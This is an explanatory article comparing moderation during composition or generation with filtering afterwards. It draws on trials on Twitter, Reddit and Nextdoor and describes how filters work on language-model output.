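# Intervening while content is being written or generated, compared with filtering it afterwards

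## What is the difference between acting while something is written and acting afterwards?

Content moderation means deciding what people may publish or read on an online service, and enforcing those decisions. Social networks, forums and comment sections have long done this mainly by removing material after it appears. Companies that run large language models (programs that write text in reply to a request) now face a similar task with their models' answers. In both settings, somebody has to choose whether to act during writing or afterwards. A platform can step in while a person is drafting a comment, or hide or delete the comment once it is posted. A developer can check an answer while the model is producing it or once it is complete.

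A *composition-time intervention* is any message, rule or block that acts on content before someone publishes it or before a model finishes writing it. *After-the-fact moderation* means hiding, demoting or removing content that someone has published or a model has finished generating. The line between the two is not always clear.

### An abusive reply, from draft to removal

When someone starts typing an insult under a post that annoys them, software can check the text from the first keystroke. On Reddit, a site made up of communities with volunteer moderators, the Post Guidance feature checks draft posts against rules the moderators have written. *Post Guidance for Online Communities* (Horta Ribeiro, West and colleagues, 2024) divides such a *draft rule* into three parts: an intervention (what the rule does), a condition (what must be true of the text) and a trigger (the event that makes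 the software check). In r/AskReddit, a community for questions, every title must end with a question mark. The condition is that the title lacks one, the trigger is any edit to the title, and the intervention is a message plus a block on posting. A rule against a list of slurs would work the same way.

Next the author presses "Reply". *Reconsidering Tweets* (2021) describes a trial in which Twitter showed a notice at this point, when nobody else can see the text yet and the author can still edit it, delete it or send it unchanged. Such a message is a *reconsideration notice*.

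If the author sends the reply anyway, the platform may still hold it back. *Proactive Moderation of Online Discussions* (2022) calls it pre-screening when moderators must approve everything before it appears, and gives the comment section of the *New York Times* as an example. Holding is slow and laborious. Even with algorithmic help, the newspaper at the time allowed comments only on top stories, for eight hours on weekdays. A platform can also hold only some contributions. In *The Risks, Benefits, and Consequences of Prepublication Moderation*, Tran, Champion and colleagues (2022) studied a Wikipedia system that holds only edits from new or anonymous contributors, while readers continue to see the last approved version of the article. A hold counts as a composition-time intervention here because the text has not reached its readers, even though the author has stopped writing.

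Once the reply is published, the target of the insult can read it, and anything the platform does is after the fact. How long the reply stays up depends on what triggers the filter. Reddit's AutoModerator, which applies moderators' keyword rules automatically, checks a post once its author has submitted it. Other filters run only after a complaint. Grüning and Katsaros (2026), in *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior*, tested one of each kind on Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours. The first filter checked only comments that at least one member had reported, and the second scored posts and comments almost immediately after they were created.

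The platform's two most important options for this comparison are *filtering from view* and *removal*. Filtering hides the reply from readers but leaves it on the site, and in the first Nextdoor trial, readers could flip a switch to see the hidden comments again. Removal deletes the reply. *Incorporating Procedural Fairness in Flag Submissions on Social Media Platforms* (2024) also lists downranking, warning labels, cutting off advertising income and suspending the account.

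The word "proactive" is ambiguous in this area. One participant in *Content Moderation Futures* (2025) said that in industry it "tends to mean getting rid of something before it's reported", but the participant used it to mean preventing the violation. *Let Community Rules Be Reflected in Online Content Moderation* (2024) avoids the ambiguity by using three categories: moderation before publication, moderation after publication, and reactive moderation, which starts only when a user flags something. Grüning and Katsaros call their second filter proactive. It acted without waiting for a report, but the post had already gone up, so it was after-the-fact moderation in the sense used here.

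### A model's answer, from request to screen

The second path starts with a request, or *prompt*. A filter can act on it before the model writes anything. When classifiers flag a prompt in Microsoft's service for hosted models, the service returns an error and advises the user to modify the prompt and try again. The model itself may also write a refusal as ordinary text.

Language models produce text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. A *streaming classifier* scores the answer as the tokens arrive and can cut it off partway. According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, when the company's streaming classifiers stop an answer, it ends with a refusal code, the policy category concerned and a short explanation.

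A *full-response check* runs after the last token, so it can judge the answer as a whole. OpenAI's moderation scores for generated text arrive only when the full text exists, even if an application shows the answer piece by piece. OpenAI's *Streaming API responses* notes that partial answers may be harder to evaluate. For example, a paragraph that opens by naming the ingredients of a poison may turn out to be advice on storing household chemicals.

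Developers can choose whether to display text as soon as it is generated or hold it for filtering first. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes two modes for Amazon's hosted models. In synchronous mode, the service holds each chunk of the answer until the filter has scanned it, which adds a delay. In asynchronous mode, the service sends each chunk immediately and scans it in the background, so the user may see some inappropriate text before the filter blocks the rest.

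Acting during writing and acting afterwards therefore don't mean quite the same thing for platforms and models. On a platform, the dividing line is publication, which also exposes readers to the text, whereas for a model it is completion, which by itself exposes nobody. An application that checks the whole answer before displaying it has moderated after the fact, yet its user has seen nothing, as with a comment that a newspaper holds for review. A streaming classifier in asynchronous mode acts during composition but may be too late to stop the user from reading the first few sentences. With models, it therefore helps to know both when the filter produced its result and what the user had read by then.

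### Ex ante and ex post

*The Virtues of Moderation* (Grimmelmann, 2015) uses legal terms to distinguish the two timings. Moderators acting *ex ante* prevent bad behaviour by using their control of the software to allow some actions and rule out others, while those acting *ex post* punish bad behaviour and repair the damage. For a single piece of content, the distinction is between acting before and after it is posted.

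According to *The Virtues of Moderation*, acting first is more consistent because the same rules apply to all content, while acting later saves effort because moderators can focus on what has gone wrong. Acting first also makes readers wait for the content. Acting later leaves unwanted content in place for a while, which is risky if the aim is also to teach people that it is unwelcome. Tran and colleagues add that people like to see their contributions appear at once, and a wait may put them off contributing again.

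The distinction also blurs over time, because a sanction imposed after one message (ex post) can influence the author before the next (ex ante). Grimmelmann's example is a person who sends a personal aside to everyone by using reply-all. Colleagues can only make pointed remarks afterwards, but after enough of them people learn to check before they send. The sanction has this effect only if the author notices it and draws the right lesson.

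### Force and notice

Timing is one of four distinctions in Grimmelmann's scheme. The others are whether software or people decide, whether they decide openly or secretly, and whether there is one central moderator or many scattered ones. He treats all four as independent, which gives sixteen possible combinations. In practice, people often conflate timing with an intervention's force and the notice it gives.

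*Force* is whether the intervention advises or prevents. *Key to Kindness* (2024), a study of moderation built into a phone keyboard, describes proactive moderation as typically "soft", meaning that it raises awareness instead of removing content or restricting accounts. Most early interventions may be soft, but they don't have to be. A Reddit draft rule can either show advice or refuse the post, at the same moment and on the same condition. A help page from Wharton, the business school, lists the options for its online community: block the content, publish it with asterisks over the keywords, publish and flag it, or hide it until someone approves it. Model developers have a similar range of options. Microsoft lets approved customers choose an "annotate only" setting, which labels content without blocking it, and OpenAI advises developers to use its scores as signals for their own policy,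 not as automatic decisions to block.

*Notice* is whether the author learns that anything has happened. Grimmelmann's transparency is broader, since it includes telling the public what the moderators did and why. A reconsideration notice informs the author. Filtering from view usually does not, and Grüning and Katsaros connect this silence with users' suspicions that a platform is secretly hiding their posts, or "shadowbanning" them. Removal often comes with a message. *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022) studied a Facebook system that either hid comments or deleted them and notified the commenters. Comparing the two actions therefore mixes the effect of deleting a comment with the effect of notifying its author. Similarly, if a block on drafts worked better than a warning label on published posts, the reason might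 be the block rather than the timing.

| Intervention | When it acts | Force | Who learns of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft rule | During drafting | Advice or block | The author |
| Reconsideration notice | At submission | Advice | The author |
| Pre-publication hold | Between submission and publication | Blocks until approval | Depends on the service |
| Filtering from view | After publication | Hides from readers | Usually nobody |
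| Removal | After publication | Deletes | Usually the author |
| Streaming classifier | During generation | Can stop the answer | Usually the person making the request |
| Full-response check | After generation, before or after display | Depends on the application | Depends on the application |

### Who can change their mind

The last column points to the largest difference between the two halves of the comparison. On a platform, the writer is a person, who may be angry. A notice might persuade them to soften or drop the reply, and a removal might affect what they write later, but they might also learn to disguise the insult.

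When a language model does the writing, cutting off its answer does not persuade it of anything, but the person making the request may adapt. Anthropic tells developers that after a refusal they must remove or rephrase the turn that triggered it, or clear the conversation, and suggests retrying on a different model. Someone who rephrases may be clarifying an innocent question or looking for a wording that gets through, and the new wording alone may not show which.

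An insult also does harm in a different way from dangerous instructions, since it hurts its target when they read it, while the instructions do harm when the person who asked for them uses them. Asking an angry commenter "are you sure?" has an obvious rationale, but it is less clear what the question would achieve with someone who deliberately sought the instructions.

### Scores, thresholds and errors

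Most of the filters above rely on a *classifier*, a program that assigns text to categories such as "harassment" or "acceptable", usually after training on examples that people have labelled. Many classifiers return a score between 0 and 1. In OpenAI's system, the score is the model's confidence that the content belongs to a category, so a score of 0.8 for violence does not measure how severe the violence is. Microsoft's filters grade severity separately, from safe to high.

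Someone has to set a *threshold*, the score at which a filter acts. In the second Nextdoor trial, the filter hid content that scored 0.70 or more for toxicity. A higher threshold leaves more acceptable content alone but also lets more violations through.

A *false positive* is acceptable content that the filter flags. The classic case is the "Scunthorpe problem", named after an English town that crude word filters block because its name contains an obscenity. A language model's refusal can also set off a filter because it mentions the harmful thing the model is refusing to help with.

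*Precision* is the share of flagged items that really violate the rule. It depends on the classifier and also on the *base rate*, the share of all content that violates the rule in the first place. If *b* is the base rate, *r* the share of violations that the filter catches, and *f* the share of acceptable content that it wrongly flags, then

precision = (b × r) / (b × r + (1 − b) × f).

Suppose a hypothetical filter catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of acceptable posts. If 1% of a million posts violate the rule, it flags 9,000 violations and 9,900 acceptable posts, for a precision of about 48%. If only 0.1% violate the rule, the same filter flags 900 violations and 9,990 acceptable posts, and its precision falls to about 8%. The *flag rate*, the share of all posts flagged rightly or wrongly, is about 1.9% in the first case and 1.1% in the second.

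The mix of content differs between stages. A filter that runs on every draft or answer mostly processes acceptable text, while one that runs only on reported comments probably processes a much higher share of violations. The same classifier at the same threshold should therefore have higher precision on reported comments, so precision figures from different stages are not directly comparable.

### Why random assignment matters

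If people who write offensive replies behave better after seeing a notice, the notice may not be the reason. They may have been at their worst when they wrote the reply, and many would have calmed down anyway. Comparing them with everyone else on the site wouldn't isolate the notice's effect either, since the two groups differed from the start.

*Random assignment* deals with this by letting chance decide who gets the intervention. In the Twitter trial, users entered the experiment the first time they wrote a reply that scored above the threshold. Half of them saw notices and half never did. Both groups had written the same kind of reply, and on average they were alike in temperament, habits and everything else that nobody measured. Any later difference between them must come from the notice or from chance, and statistical tests indicate how often chance alone would produce a difference that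 large. On social platforms, however, people in the two groups talk to each other. If the notice makes one group politer, the other group receives politer replies too, and the measured difference may understate the effect.

When researchers can't assign people at random, they can sometimes compare cases just above and below a threshold instead. A comment that scores just below the threshold for deletion is probably much like one that scores just above it, but the platform is more likely to delete the second. Researchers can compare what happens after each to estimate the effect of deletion, at least for comments near the threshold. Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West used this method, called a *regression discontinuity design*, on Facebook. Researchers can't learn much from it about comments that score far above the threshold, which include the most blatant abuse.

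## Do notices asking people to reconsider change what they post?

A reconsideration notice leaves the decision with the author, so it works only if some authors change their minds. In a six-week trial on Twitter in 2021, users who got the notices sent 6.4% fewer offensive replies than users who didn't. But most notices changed nothing, and people responded to them less over time. Trials of other kinds of advice have had mixed results, and many were much smaller or took place on simulated platforms.

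### The Twitter trial

In *Reconsidering Tweets*, Matthew Katsaros, Kathy Yang and Lauren Fratamico report on a trial of 219,052 users that ran from 26 February to 8 April 2021. The trial randomly assigned 109,501 users to a group that got notices and 109,551 to a control group that got none.

A reply qualified for a notice if it was in English, responded to someone else's tweet and reached a set score on Twitter's classifier. The score estimated how likely the text was to contain harmful material such as threats, sexual harassment or personal attacks. Users got at most two notices a day. The notice showed the reply again and asked whether the user wanted to review it before sending, editing or deleting it.

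Before the launch, the researchers checked how often the classifier was right when it flagged a reply. They sent outside raters 2,500 flagged replies from a single week, but some had been removed or made private, which left 1,929. Five people read each reply, together with the tweet it answered, and decided whether it was toxic, meaning rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make someone leave a discussion. For 95% of the replies, most of the five raters said it was, so the classifier's precision was about 95%. That is high, but the standard was broad, since rudeness alone could be enough. Because the raters saw only flagged replies, the audit didn't measure how many offensive replies the classifier missed.

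Over the six weeks, users in the control group sent an average of 6.20 offensive replies, and users in the treated group sent an average of 5.80. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about once in ten million trials. Treated users sent slightly more replies overall (201 against 199), but chance could easily explain that difference. The notices therefore don't seem to have driven people out of conversations, a common worry about moderation.

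### What people did with the notices

Users sent 69% of the flagged replies unchanged, cancelled 9% and revised 22%. To see whether the revisions were improvements, the researchers compared 100 edited replies from the first week with their originals. Of these, 37% had become milder, usually because the user had removed a swear word or an insult. Another 60% were as offensive as before, and 3% were worse.

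The edits that made no difference took several forms. In 23% of all the edited replies, the person changed nothing of substance. In 18%, they disguised a swear word, for example with asterisks, and in 9% they abbreviated something. These figures are rough because all three researchers gave the same label to only 69 of the 100 replies, and the sample was so small that the true share of milder edits could plausibly be anywhere from 28% to 47%.

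Outside raters reached a similar result when they read 1,113 edited replies without seeing the originals and judged 34% of them not toxic. Raters in the earlier audit had judged 5% of flagged replies harmless without any editing, so editing probably made slightly less than 34% of the replies non-toxic.

For every 100 notices, users cancelled about nine replies and made about seven inoffensive. They posted the other 84 or so either unchanged or revised but still offensive.

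### Where the drop came from

The notices stopped or cleaned up about 16% of flagged replies, but offensive replies fell by only 6.4%, mainly because most of them never triggered a notice. The average control user sent 6.20 offensive replies in six weeks but composed only 2.06 that qualified for a notice. The researchers don't explain this gap, but the limit of two notices a day probably accounts for part of it, because a minority of users sent a great many offensive replies.

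The trial's figures also make it possible to estimate how much of the drop came from the notices' immediate effect. The following arithmetic is not in the paper:

- Treated users composed 212,848 flagged replies, or about 1.94 each. Cancelling or cleaning up 16% of them removes about 0.31 offensive replies per user.
- Control users composed 226,095 flagged replies, or about 2.06 each. Treated users therefore composed about 0.12 fewer in the first place.

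Together these make 0.43, which agrees with the observed difference of 0.40, given its standard error of 0.07 (how far an estimate typically strays by chance). By this estimate, nearly three quarters of the drop came from changes to the reply that triggered the notice, and the rest from people writing fewer offensive replies.

The researchers counted offensive replies with the same classifier that triggered the notices, so someone who disguised a swear word might have lowered their reply's score without making it any kinder. Disguised and abbreviated words made up 27% of edits, or about 0.12 replies per user. If the classifier had missed all of these, the expected drop would have been about 0.55 instead of 0.43, and 0.55 is two standard errors above the observed drop. Disguise therefore probably explains little of the measured effect.

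### Did the effect last?

People cancelled 11% of replies after their first notice, and the share fell with each further notice. The researchers followed the same people from one notice to the next, so the decline was not just because less responsive users got more notices. People who went on to get five or more notices cancelled their first flagged reply as often as people who only ever got one, but they became more likely to send their replies unchanged with each further notice. The researchers suggest varying the wording and design of notices to keep them effective.

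Treated users also became less likely to write further flagged replies:

| Flagged replies composed | Control users | Treated users | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 109,446 | 109,394 | 0.0% |
| At least 2 | 41,532 | 39,731 | −4.3% |
| At least 3 | 21,979 | 20,164 | −8.3% |
| At least 4 | 13,885 | 12,294 | −11.5% |
| At least 5 | 9,450 | 8,232 | −12.9% |

The paper's discussion puts the reduction at five or more replies at 20%, but the counts in its own table give 12.9%.

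The researchers see this as a sustained change in behaviour, but there are other possible explanations. Someone who cancels an insult gets no angry reply, so the quarrel may end before they write another. Some users may also have learned to disguise offensive language in their first drafts so that the classifier would miss it. And because the notices continued throughout the trial, it can't show what people would have done once the notices stopped.

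Control users posted an average of about four offensive replies that never qualified for a notice. If treated users had become more careful in general and cut these by 6% too, the total drop should have been about 0.67 replies per user. The observed drop was only 0.40, so the change was probably confined mostly to the kinds of reply that triggered notices.

There is some evidence that the notices made the conversations that followed less offensive, though the effect was small. When people outside the trial answered flagged replies, 2.9% of their answers to treated users were offensive, against 3.1% of those to control users. Chance alone would produce a gap this large about 2% of the time.

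The researchers had also expected treated users to delete fewer tweets after posting, because they thought notices catch people in a "hot state", before they post something they later regret. Users in both groups deleted about 18 tweets each. This is only weak evidence against the idea, because offensive replies made up about 3% of all replies, and a change in how many of them people regretted would be hard to detect among all their other deletions.

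### Company figures and controlled trials

Twitter paid for the trial and employed all three researchers at the time, but *Reconsidering Tweets* was peer reviewed and published at a conference in May 2022. It also reports results unfavorable to the company, such as no change in deletions and many edits that improved nothing. Twitter's own announcement was more enthusiastic, and it dates the trial to late 2021 instead of the spring.

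Other evidence comes only from companies. Nextdoor (2019) introduced a "Kindness Reminder", which appears before a potentially hurtful comment is posted and lets its author edit or withhold it. Axios' *Nextdoor says communities' self-moderation works* (2022) relays the company's claim that a third of people edited or withheld a post after seeing this reminder or a similar warning about racism. For 2023, Nextdoor reported 36% for the Kindness Reminder alone.

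Nextdoor's figures are close to Twitter's, where users cancelled or revised 31% of flagged replies. But only about half of those changes at Twitter removed the offensive content, and offensive replies fell by 6.4% overall. Nextdoor's percentages don't show how many edits were improvements, or how many people would have changed their posts without a reminder. The share of users who change their posts could therefore be several times larger than the effect on what readers see.

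### Showing the rules before anyone writes

A platform can also give everyone the same advice before they start writing. This needs no classifier, so it can't wrongly single anyone out, but most people who see it weren't going to break the rules.

*Posting Rules in Science Discussions Prevents Problems & Increases Participation* (Matias, 2016) describes a test of posted rules on r/science, a Reddit community that then had 13.5 million subscribers. For 29 days, software placed the rules at the top of randomly chosen discussions. The moderators arranged not to know which discussions had the rules, so this couldn't influence which comments they removed. The experiment covered 2,190 discussions and 18,264 comments from newcomers. Displaying the rules made a newcomer's comment 8 percentage points more likely to comply and increased the number of newcomer comments by 70%. The peer-reviewed version,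 *Preventing Harassment and Increasing Group Participation Through Social Norms*, appeared in 2019 with the same main results.

The two effects change the moderators' workload in opposite directions. In the month before the experiment, moderators removed about 52% of newcomers' comments. Suppose a discussion without the rules attracts 100 newcomer comments, of which moderators remove 52. With the rules, it would attract about 170, and moderators would remove 44% of them, or about 75. The discussion would gain 47 acceptable comments, but moderators would have 23 more to remove. Matias acknowledges that total removals may have gone up. He also couldn't tell whether the rules made people behave better or attracted people who were already better behaved.

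Kim, McDonald and colleagues (2022), including Katsaros, ran a similar experiment with Nextdoor in *Promoting Online Civility Through Platform Architecture*. When a post had attracted 70 comments, the company invited its author to start a group on the topic, and 312 did. In randomly selected groups, new members saw a screen with four short guidelines before they entered for the first time. Members reported 0.33% of comments in those groups, compared with 0.72% in the groups without guidelines.

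The comments themselves don't seem to have become more civil, despite what looks like a large improvement. Student raters read 2,000 of them, without relying on members' reports, and classed 53.8% as civil in the groups with guidelines and 58.8% in the groups without. They classed 15.9% and 14.3% as uncivil, respectively, a difference that chance could easily explain. The groups with guidelines did slightly better on an automated measure of moral language.

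The guidelines may have made members more tolerant, or less inclined to report each other, without changing what they wrote. Reports were also rare, so a few quarrelsome groups could have influenced the result. The same caution applies to the raters' figures, because the researchers randomly assigned whole groups but compared individual comments.

General messages have also failed. *Promoting civil discourse on social media using nudges* (Celadin, Panizza and Capraro, 2024) tested seven of them on 4,081 people, who saw a message as they entered a simulated newsfeed. Some messages described what other people do or approve of, while others encouraged empathy, calm or careful thought. None significantly changed how much people engaged with harmful content, which suggests that a general appeal on arrival has little effect. This doesn't contradict the Twitter result, because the experiment did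 not measure how people reword an insult they have already written.

A more elaborate version had some success. In *Can Platform Design Encourage Curiosity?*, Neubrander, Reiter-Haas and colleagues (2026) recruited 2,282 American adults to try a new social media app, where they spent 15 minutes discussing energy and climate with accounts that were really AI bots. One group used the standard app. A second saw instructions encouraging them to "spark curiosity" and ask questions. A third got the same instructions and a changed interface, where the box for new posts read "What are you curious about?" and a "Thought-provoking" button replaced "Like".

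In the standard version, 52% of posts contained a question mark. The instructions raised this to 74.7%, and adding the interface raised it to 79%. The average toxicity score of posts fell from 0.043 to about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. Both are very low, as one might expect with polite bots and a topic the researchers chose partly because it wasn't the most divisive available.

The researchers found no significant change in questions or toxicity in the comments people wrote under other accounts' posts. Participants also wrote fewer of these comments, about 4.1 each instead of 4.6. This limits what we can conclude about abuse from the experiment, because the Twitter notices concerned only replies.

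### Warnings during drafting

A tool can also react to a draft as the user writes it. In *Thread With Caution*, Chang, Schluger and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2022) built a browser extension called ConvoWizard for r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit community where people debate their opinions. It used a model that the researchers had trained on comments removed by the community's moderators to estimate how likely a conversation is to turn uncivil.

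When someone pressed "reply", ConvoWizard warned them if the conversation was already tense, meaning that the model's estimate was above 0.55. It then recalculated the estimate every five seconds with the unfinished draft included, showing a red background if the draft might raise the tension and a green one if it might lower it. The researchers worded the messages as information about the conversation, to avoid blaming the writer or telling them what to do.

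In the first phase, 47 people used the tool for a month and filled in a survey. Just over half said it had stopped them from posting something they would have regretted. In the second phase, which 14 people completed, the tool switched on or off at random for each discussion. The researchers compared 334 pairs of drafting sessions, matched by author and by how tense the conversation was.

In tense conversations, people spent an average of 189.5 seconds on a reply with the tool and 174.2 seconds without it, an increase of about 9%. As they wrote, the estimated risk tended to fall with the tool on (correlation −0.06) and rise with it off (0.05), but both trends were very weak.

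It is hard to know how much of this was real improvement. The researchers measured risk with the same model that produced the colours, and one participant described rewording a reply "until it stopped showing up orange". A reply can score better without seeming friendlier to the recipient. Drafting time also rose by about 7% in calm conversations, where the tool displayed no warning about the existing discussion. That increase wasn't statistically significant, but it is close enough to 9% that the warnings themselves may not have slowed people down.

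The participants were also unusual. They had volunteered for a study about incivility in a community that values good-faith debate, and the researchers screened out people with no history there. Even so, 61.7% said false alarms were a common problem, and one stopped paying much attention because the feedback kept changing. People who hadn't volunteered would probably have less patience with these problems.

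### Suggesting a milder wording

A notice that only asks people to reconsider leaves them to find better words themselves, and many of Twitter's users didn't. A language model can offer a replacement. *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 1,574 people in October 2022. The study paired supporters and opponents of gun regulation for online conversations. In some pairs, the model GPT-3 intercepted some of one person's messages before they went out and suggested three alternatives to each. These restated the other person's point, acknowledged their view or made the message more polite. The sender could use a suggestion, edit it or keep the original.

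People accepted about two-thirds of the suggestions. Their partners reported better conversations, and both sides became more willing to let political opponents express their views. Participants' positions on guns did not change. The acceptance rate is far higher than the share of Twitter users who softened a reply, but the situations were very different. The model made suggestions at regular intervals whether or not a message was rude, and participants had agreed to talk with someone they disagreed with, whereas Twitter users were often already arguing.

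*Detecting and Enhancing Intellectual Humility in Online Political Discourse* (D'Alonzo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a comparable experiment with a newer model, GPT-4.1. Participants discussed abortion, climate change or immigration with AI personas on a simulated site. The researchers wanted comments to show intellectual humility, which means recognising the limits of one's own knowledge. If a treated participant's draft didn't show it, the site held the comment back and suggested how to improve it, but the participant could still post the original.

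The researchers scored each comment as arrogant (−1), neutral (0) or humble (1). Among the 355 people in the analysis, the suggestions raised the average score by about 0.25, equivalent to moving one in four comments up a step, from arrogant to neutral or from neutral to humble. People who received the suggestions didn't write fewer comments or rate themselves as any humbler afterwards.

GPT-4.1 judged the drafts, wrote the suggestions and scored the results, so part of the gain may reflect the model's criteria for humility more than a human reader's. The site also intervened very often, holding back at least one comment from 170 of the 175 people in the treated group, because even neutral comments triggered a suggestion. Paid participants may tolerate this for the length of a study, but users of a real platform would probably tire of it quickly, since the response to Twitter's much rarer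 notices faded within weeks.

Both experiments took place in conversations the researchers arranged. Nextdoor has added generative AI to the reminders on its live platform, but its 36% figure combines the AI version with the older one, so it doesn't show whether suggested wording helps.

Suggested wording also risks changing what the author is arguing, which a simple notice doesn't. Argyle and colleagues checked that the rewritten messages stayed on the same topics, but a rewrite can keep the topic and still change the position. *AI tools can quietly shift your opinions* (Mehrotra, 2026) reports on a study in which AI tools consistently nudged social media posts towards one side of a debate, even when instructed to preserve the meaning. If many people accepted such suggestions, a platform could shift a public debate towards one side while trying only to make it more polite.

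Language models can also try to persuade people after they have posted. In *Taming toxic talk*, Foote, Kumar and colleagues (2026) worked with seven large Reddit communities and invited people who had recently posted toxic content to talk with a chatbot about it. Among the 893 people in the trial, they found no significant change in toxic behaviour over the following month.

The two trials are not enough to conclude that advice works before posting and fails afterwards. Most of Twitter's effect came from changes to the reply that the user was about to send, and the chatbot started its conversations too late to change such a reply. The Reddit trial was also too small to detect an effect the size of Twitter's. If toxic posting varied as much between its participants as offensive replies did between Twitter users, only a drop of more than about a third would have been statistically significant.

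## What happens when a community's rules are enforced in the draft?

Twitter's notices applied one standard to everyone and let authors decide whether to post. On Reddit, each community's volunteer moderators write their own rules for drafts, and these can block a post outright. In a randomised trial in 2023, people whose drafts were checked against such rules submitted 13% fewer posts than a control group, but slightly more of their posts stayed up. Moderators and filters had far fewer posts to remove, mainly because people submitted fewer.

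### What the rules checked

Horta Ribeiro and colleagues tested a version of Post Guidance whose rules could only check for keywords or patterns of characters, such as the question mark that r/AskReddit requires at the end of a title. The paper's other sample rules mostly concern form, such as a minimum length of 25 characters or a ban on web addresses in titles. One community listed dozens of keywords, including "broken", "error" and "how do I", to tell people that it doesn't allow requests for technical support. Such common words also appear in acceptable posts, and the moderators set the rule to show a message without blocking the post. Another community used a rule to welcome people whenever the title box was empty. None of the sample rules deals with insults or threats, so the trial is better evidence about following a community's rules than about abuse.

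Editing a draft can satisfy only some of these rules. Someone who forgot a question mark can add one and post, but no rewording will make a request for help with a faulty headset acceptable. The moderators would presumably be happy for that person to ask elsewhere.

### The Reddit trial

Reddit ran the trial in 33 communities over 63 days, from July to September 2023. In the first 35 days, it enrolled the 97,616 people who opened one of these communities' pages for writing a post on a desktop computer, excluding users of the site's old design. Reddit randomly chose who would have the rules enforced in their drafts, and the researchers followed each person's activity in that community for 28 days. Two of the four researchers worked at Reddit at the time.

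| | Control group | Group with draft rules | Change per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts started | 85,421 | 80,593 | −5.7% |
| Posts submitted | 53,500 | 46,522 | −13.0% |
| Posts still up after 72 hours | 23,268 | 24,527 | +5.8% |

The gain in surviving posts is the least certain of the three, since the true figure could plausibly lie between 0.6% and 11.2%. The paper also has small inconsistencies. The counts in the table work out to a gain of 5.3% instead of 5.8%, and the list of variables gives the survival period as 24 hours.

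The trial comes close to directly comparing enforcement during writing with enforcement afterwards. In both groups, AutoModerator still checked posts, other members could report them and moderators could remove them. Only the treated group also had draft rules, so the differences between the groups measure what those rules add to removal. Some communities could have the same condition, such as a forbidden word, in both AutoModerator and their draft rules. In those communities, treated users met the rule while writing, and control users met it only after pressing "post".

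Some of the effect may come from telling authors more clearly what is wrong, not just from telling them earlier. A draft rule usually explains the problem, whereas people often don't notice that a community has removed their post. Three years later, in October 2026, Reddit began testing automatic messages for authors whose posts a moderator had removed without giving a reason, according to Releasebot's *Reddit Release Notes* (2026), which republishes the company's changelogs.

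The trial also can't show how well draft rules would work alone, because removal stayed in place for everyone.

### Fixing a post or giving up

Moderators and filters removed 30,232 of the control group's posts and 21,995 of the treated group's, a difference of 8,237. The two groups were almost the same size, so the counts give a rough idea of where this difference came from. The following breakdown is not in the paper:

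- Treated users had 1,259 more surviving posts, which is 15% of the difference.
- They submitted 6,978 fewer posts, which is the other 85%.

The ratio of people who gave up to people who fixed their posts is probably lower than the five or six to one that this seems to imply, because submissions can fall without anyone giving up. If AutoModerator removes a control user's post for lacking a question mark, and the user adds one and posts again, that counts as two submissions and one surviving post. A treated user who corrects the same mistake in the draft submits only once.

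Repeat attempts might also explain why treated users started fewer posts. The researchers call this result curious, presumably because people see draft rules only after they begin writing. If treated users had submitted the same share of their drafts as control users, the fall in starts alone would have reduced submissions by about 3,000. The remaining 4,000 or so lost submissions were drafts that people began but didn't submit. Treated users may have started fewer posts because they no longer needed second attempts, but some may also have given up once and not come back. The published figures don't show how much each contributed.

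Draft rules may also have discouraged some people from submitting posts that would have survived. If so, people must have fixed more than 1,259 posts, because the fixes also had to make up for those lost posts.

The number of surviving posts rose even though submissions fell, so most of the posts that people gave up on would probably have been removed anyway. The communities lost little when people gave up early, and the writers avoided finishing posts that nobody would see.

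### The moderators' workload

AutoModerator removed 34.9% less content from treated users, and other members reported their posts 9.4% less often. Both changes save work for moderators, who review reports and many automatic removals. Removals by Reddit's own staff fell by 9.2%, but that result is no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of outcomes tested.

Removals by the communities' human moderators were 2.7% higher in the treated group, a difference that chance could easily explain. Treated users submitted 13% fewer posts, so moderators seem to have removed a larger share of those posts.

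When the researchers compared only users who submitted at least one post, human removals were 17.7% higher in the treated group. They suspect that some people learned from the rules shown during drafting how to reword a forbidden post so that AutoModerator would miss it. But the 17.7% adds little to what the overall figures already imply. If the number of people submitting fell by about as much as the number of posts, roughly the same total of removals divided among fewer people would be an increase of about 18% per person.

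The larger share may also reflect good-faith edits. For example, someone may add a missing question mark to an off-topic question. AutoModerator would have removed the original for its punctuation, but now a human moderator has to remove the question for its subject.

### Readers' responses and later participation

Over the four weeks, treated users' posts received 28.6% more comments, 26.6% more views and 36.1% more upvotes. These are totals for each user, so they partly reflect the larger number of surviving posts. Treated users received about 22% more comments per surviving post.

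The researchers take this as a sign of better posts, and it may be, but the estimates are very imprecise, with a plausible range for comments of 8% to 53%. Both groups also posted in the same communities and competed for the same readers, so part of the gain may have come at the control group's expense. The researchers acknowledge that the advantage might shrink once everyone had draft rules.

They had also expected people whose posts succeeded to become more involved in the community, but this didn't happen. The number of days on which people visited, voted or contributed fell by 1% to 2%, and none of these changes was statistically significant.

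The result was very different among people who submitted a post. In this group, treated users contributed on 29.5% more days than control users. The researchers suggest that draft rules encourage those who succeed and discourage those who don't. But this comparison is no longer randomized, because the rules had already put some treated users off posting. If these were mostly casual visitors, the treated users who remained would have been more committed from the start. This confounder seems likely, although the researchers write that they couldn't think of any particular one.

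### Which communities benefited

About 54% of participants hadn't visited their community in the previous 90 days. Enforcing rules in the draft didn't affect them significantly differently from everyone else on any of the 13 outcomes, even though newcomers are the least likely to know the rules. Apparently, regular members also forget the rules or have never read them.

Results varied much more between communities. The researchers compared communities where AutoModerator had previously acted on more than 8% of posts with the rest. The ratio of treated to control users' surviving posts was 20.3% higher in the first group. If both groups contributed equally to the total, that would mean a gain of about 16% in the first group and a loss of about 4% in the second. Communities that had relied little on automatic removal may therefore have seen no increase in surviving posts.

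Communities with more than seven draft rules also saw a larger gain in surviving posts and a much larger fall in automatic removals. But reports fell less there than in communities with fewer rules, or rose. The researchers suggest that draft rules may let through more borderline posts, which moderators accept but some members think break the rules.

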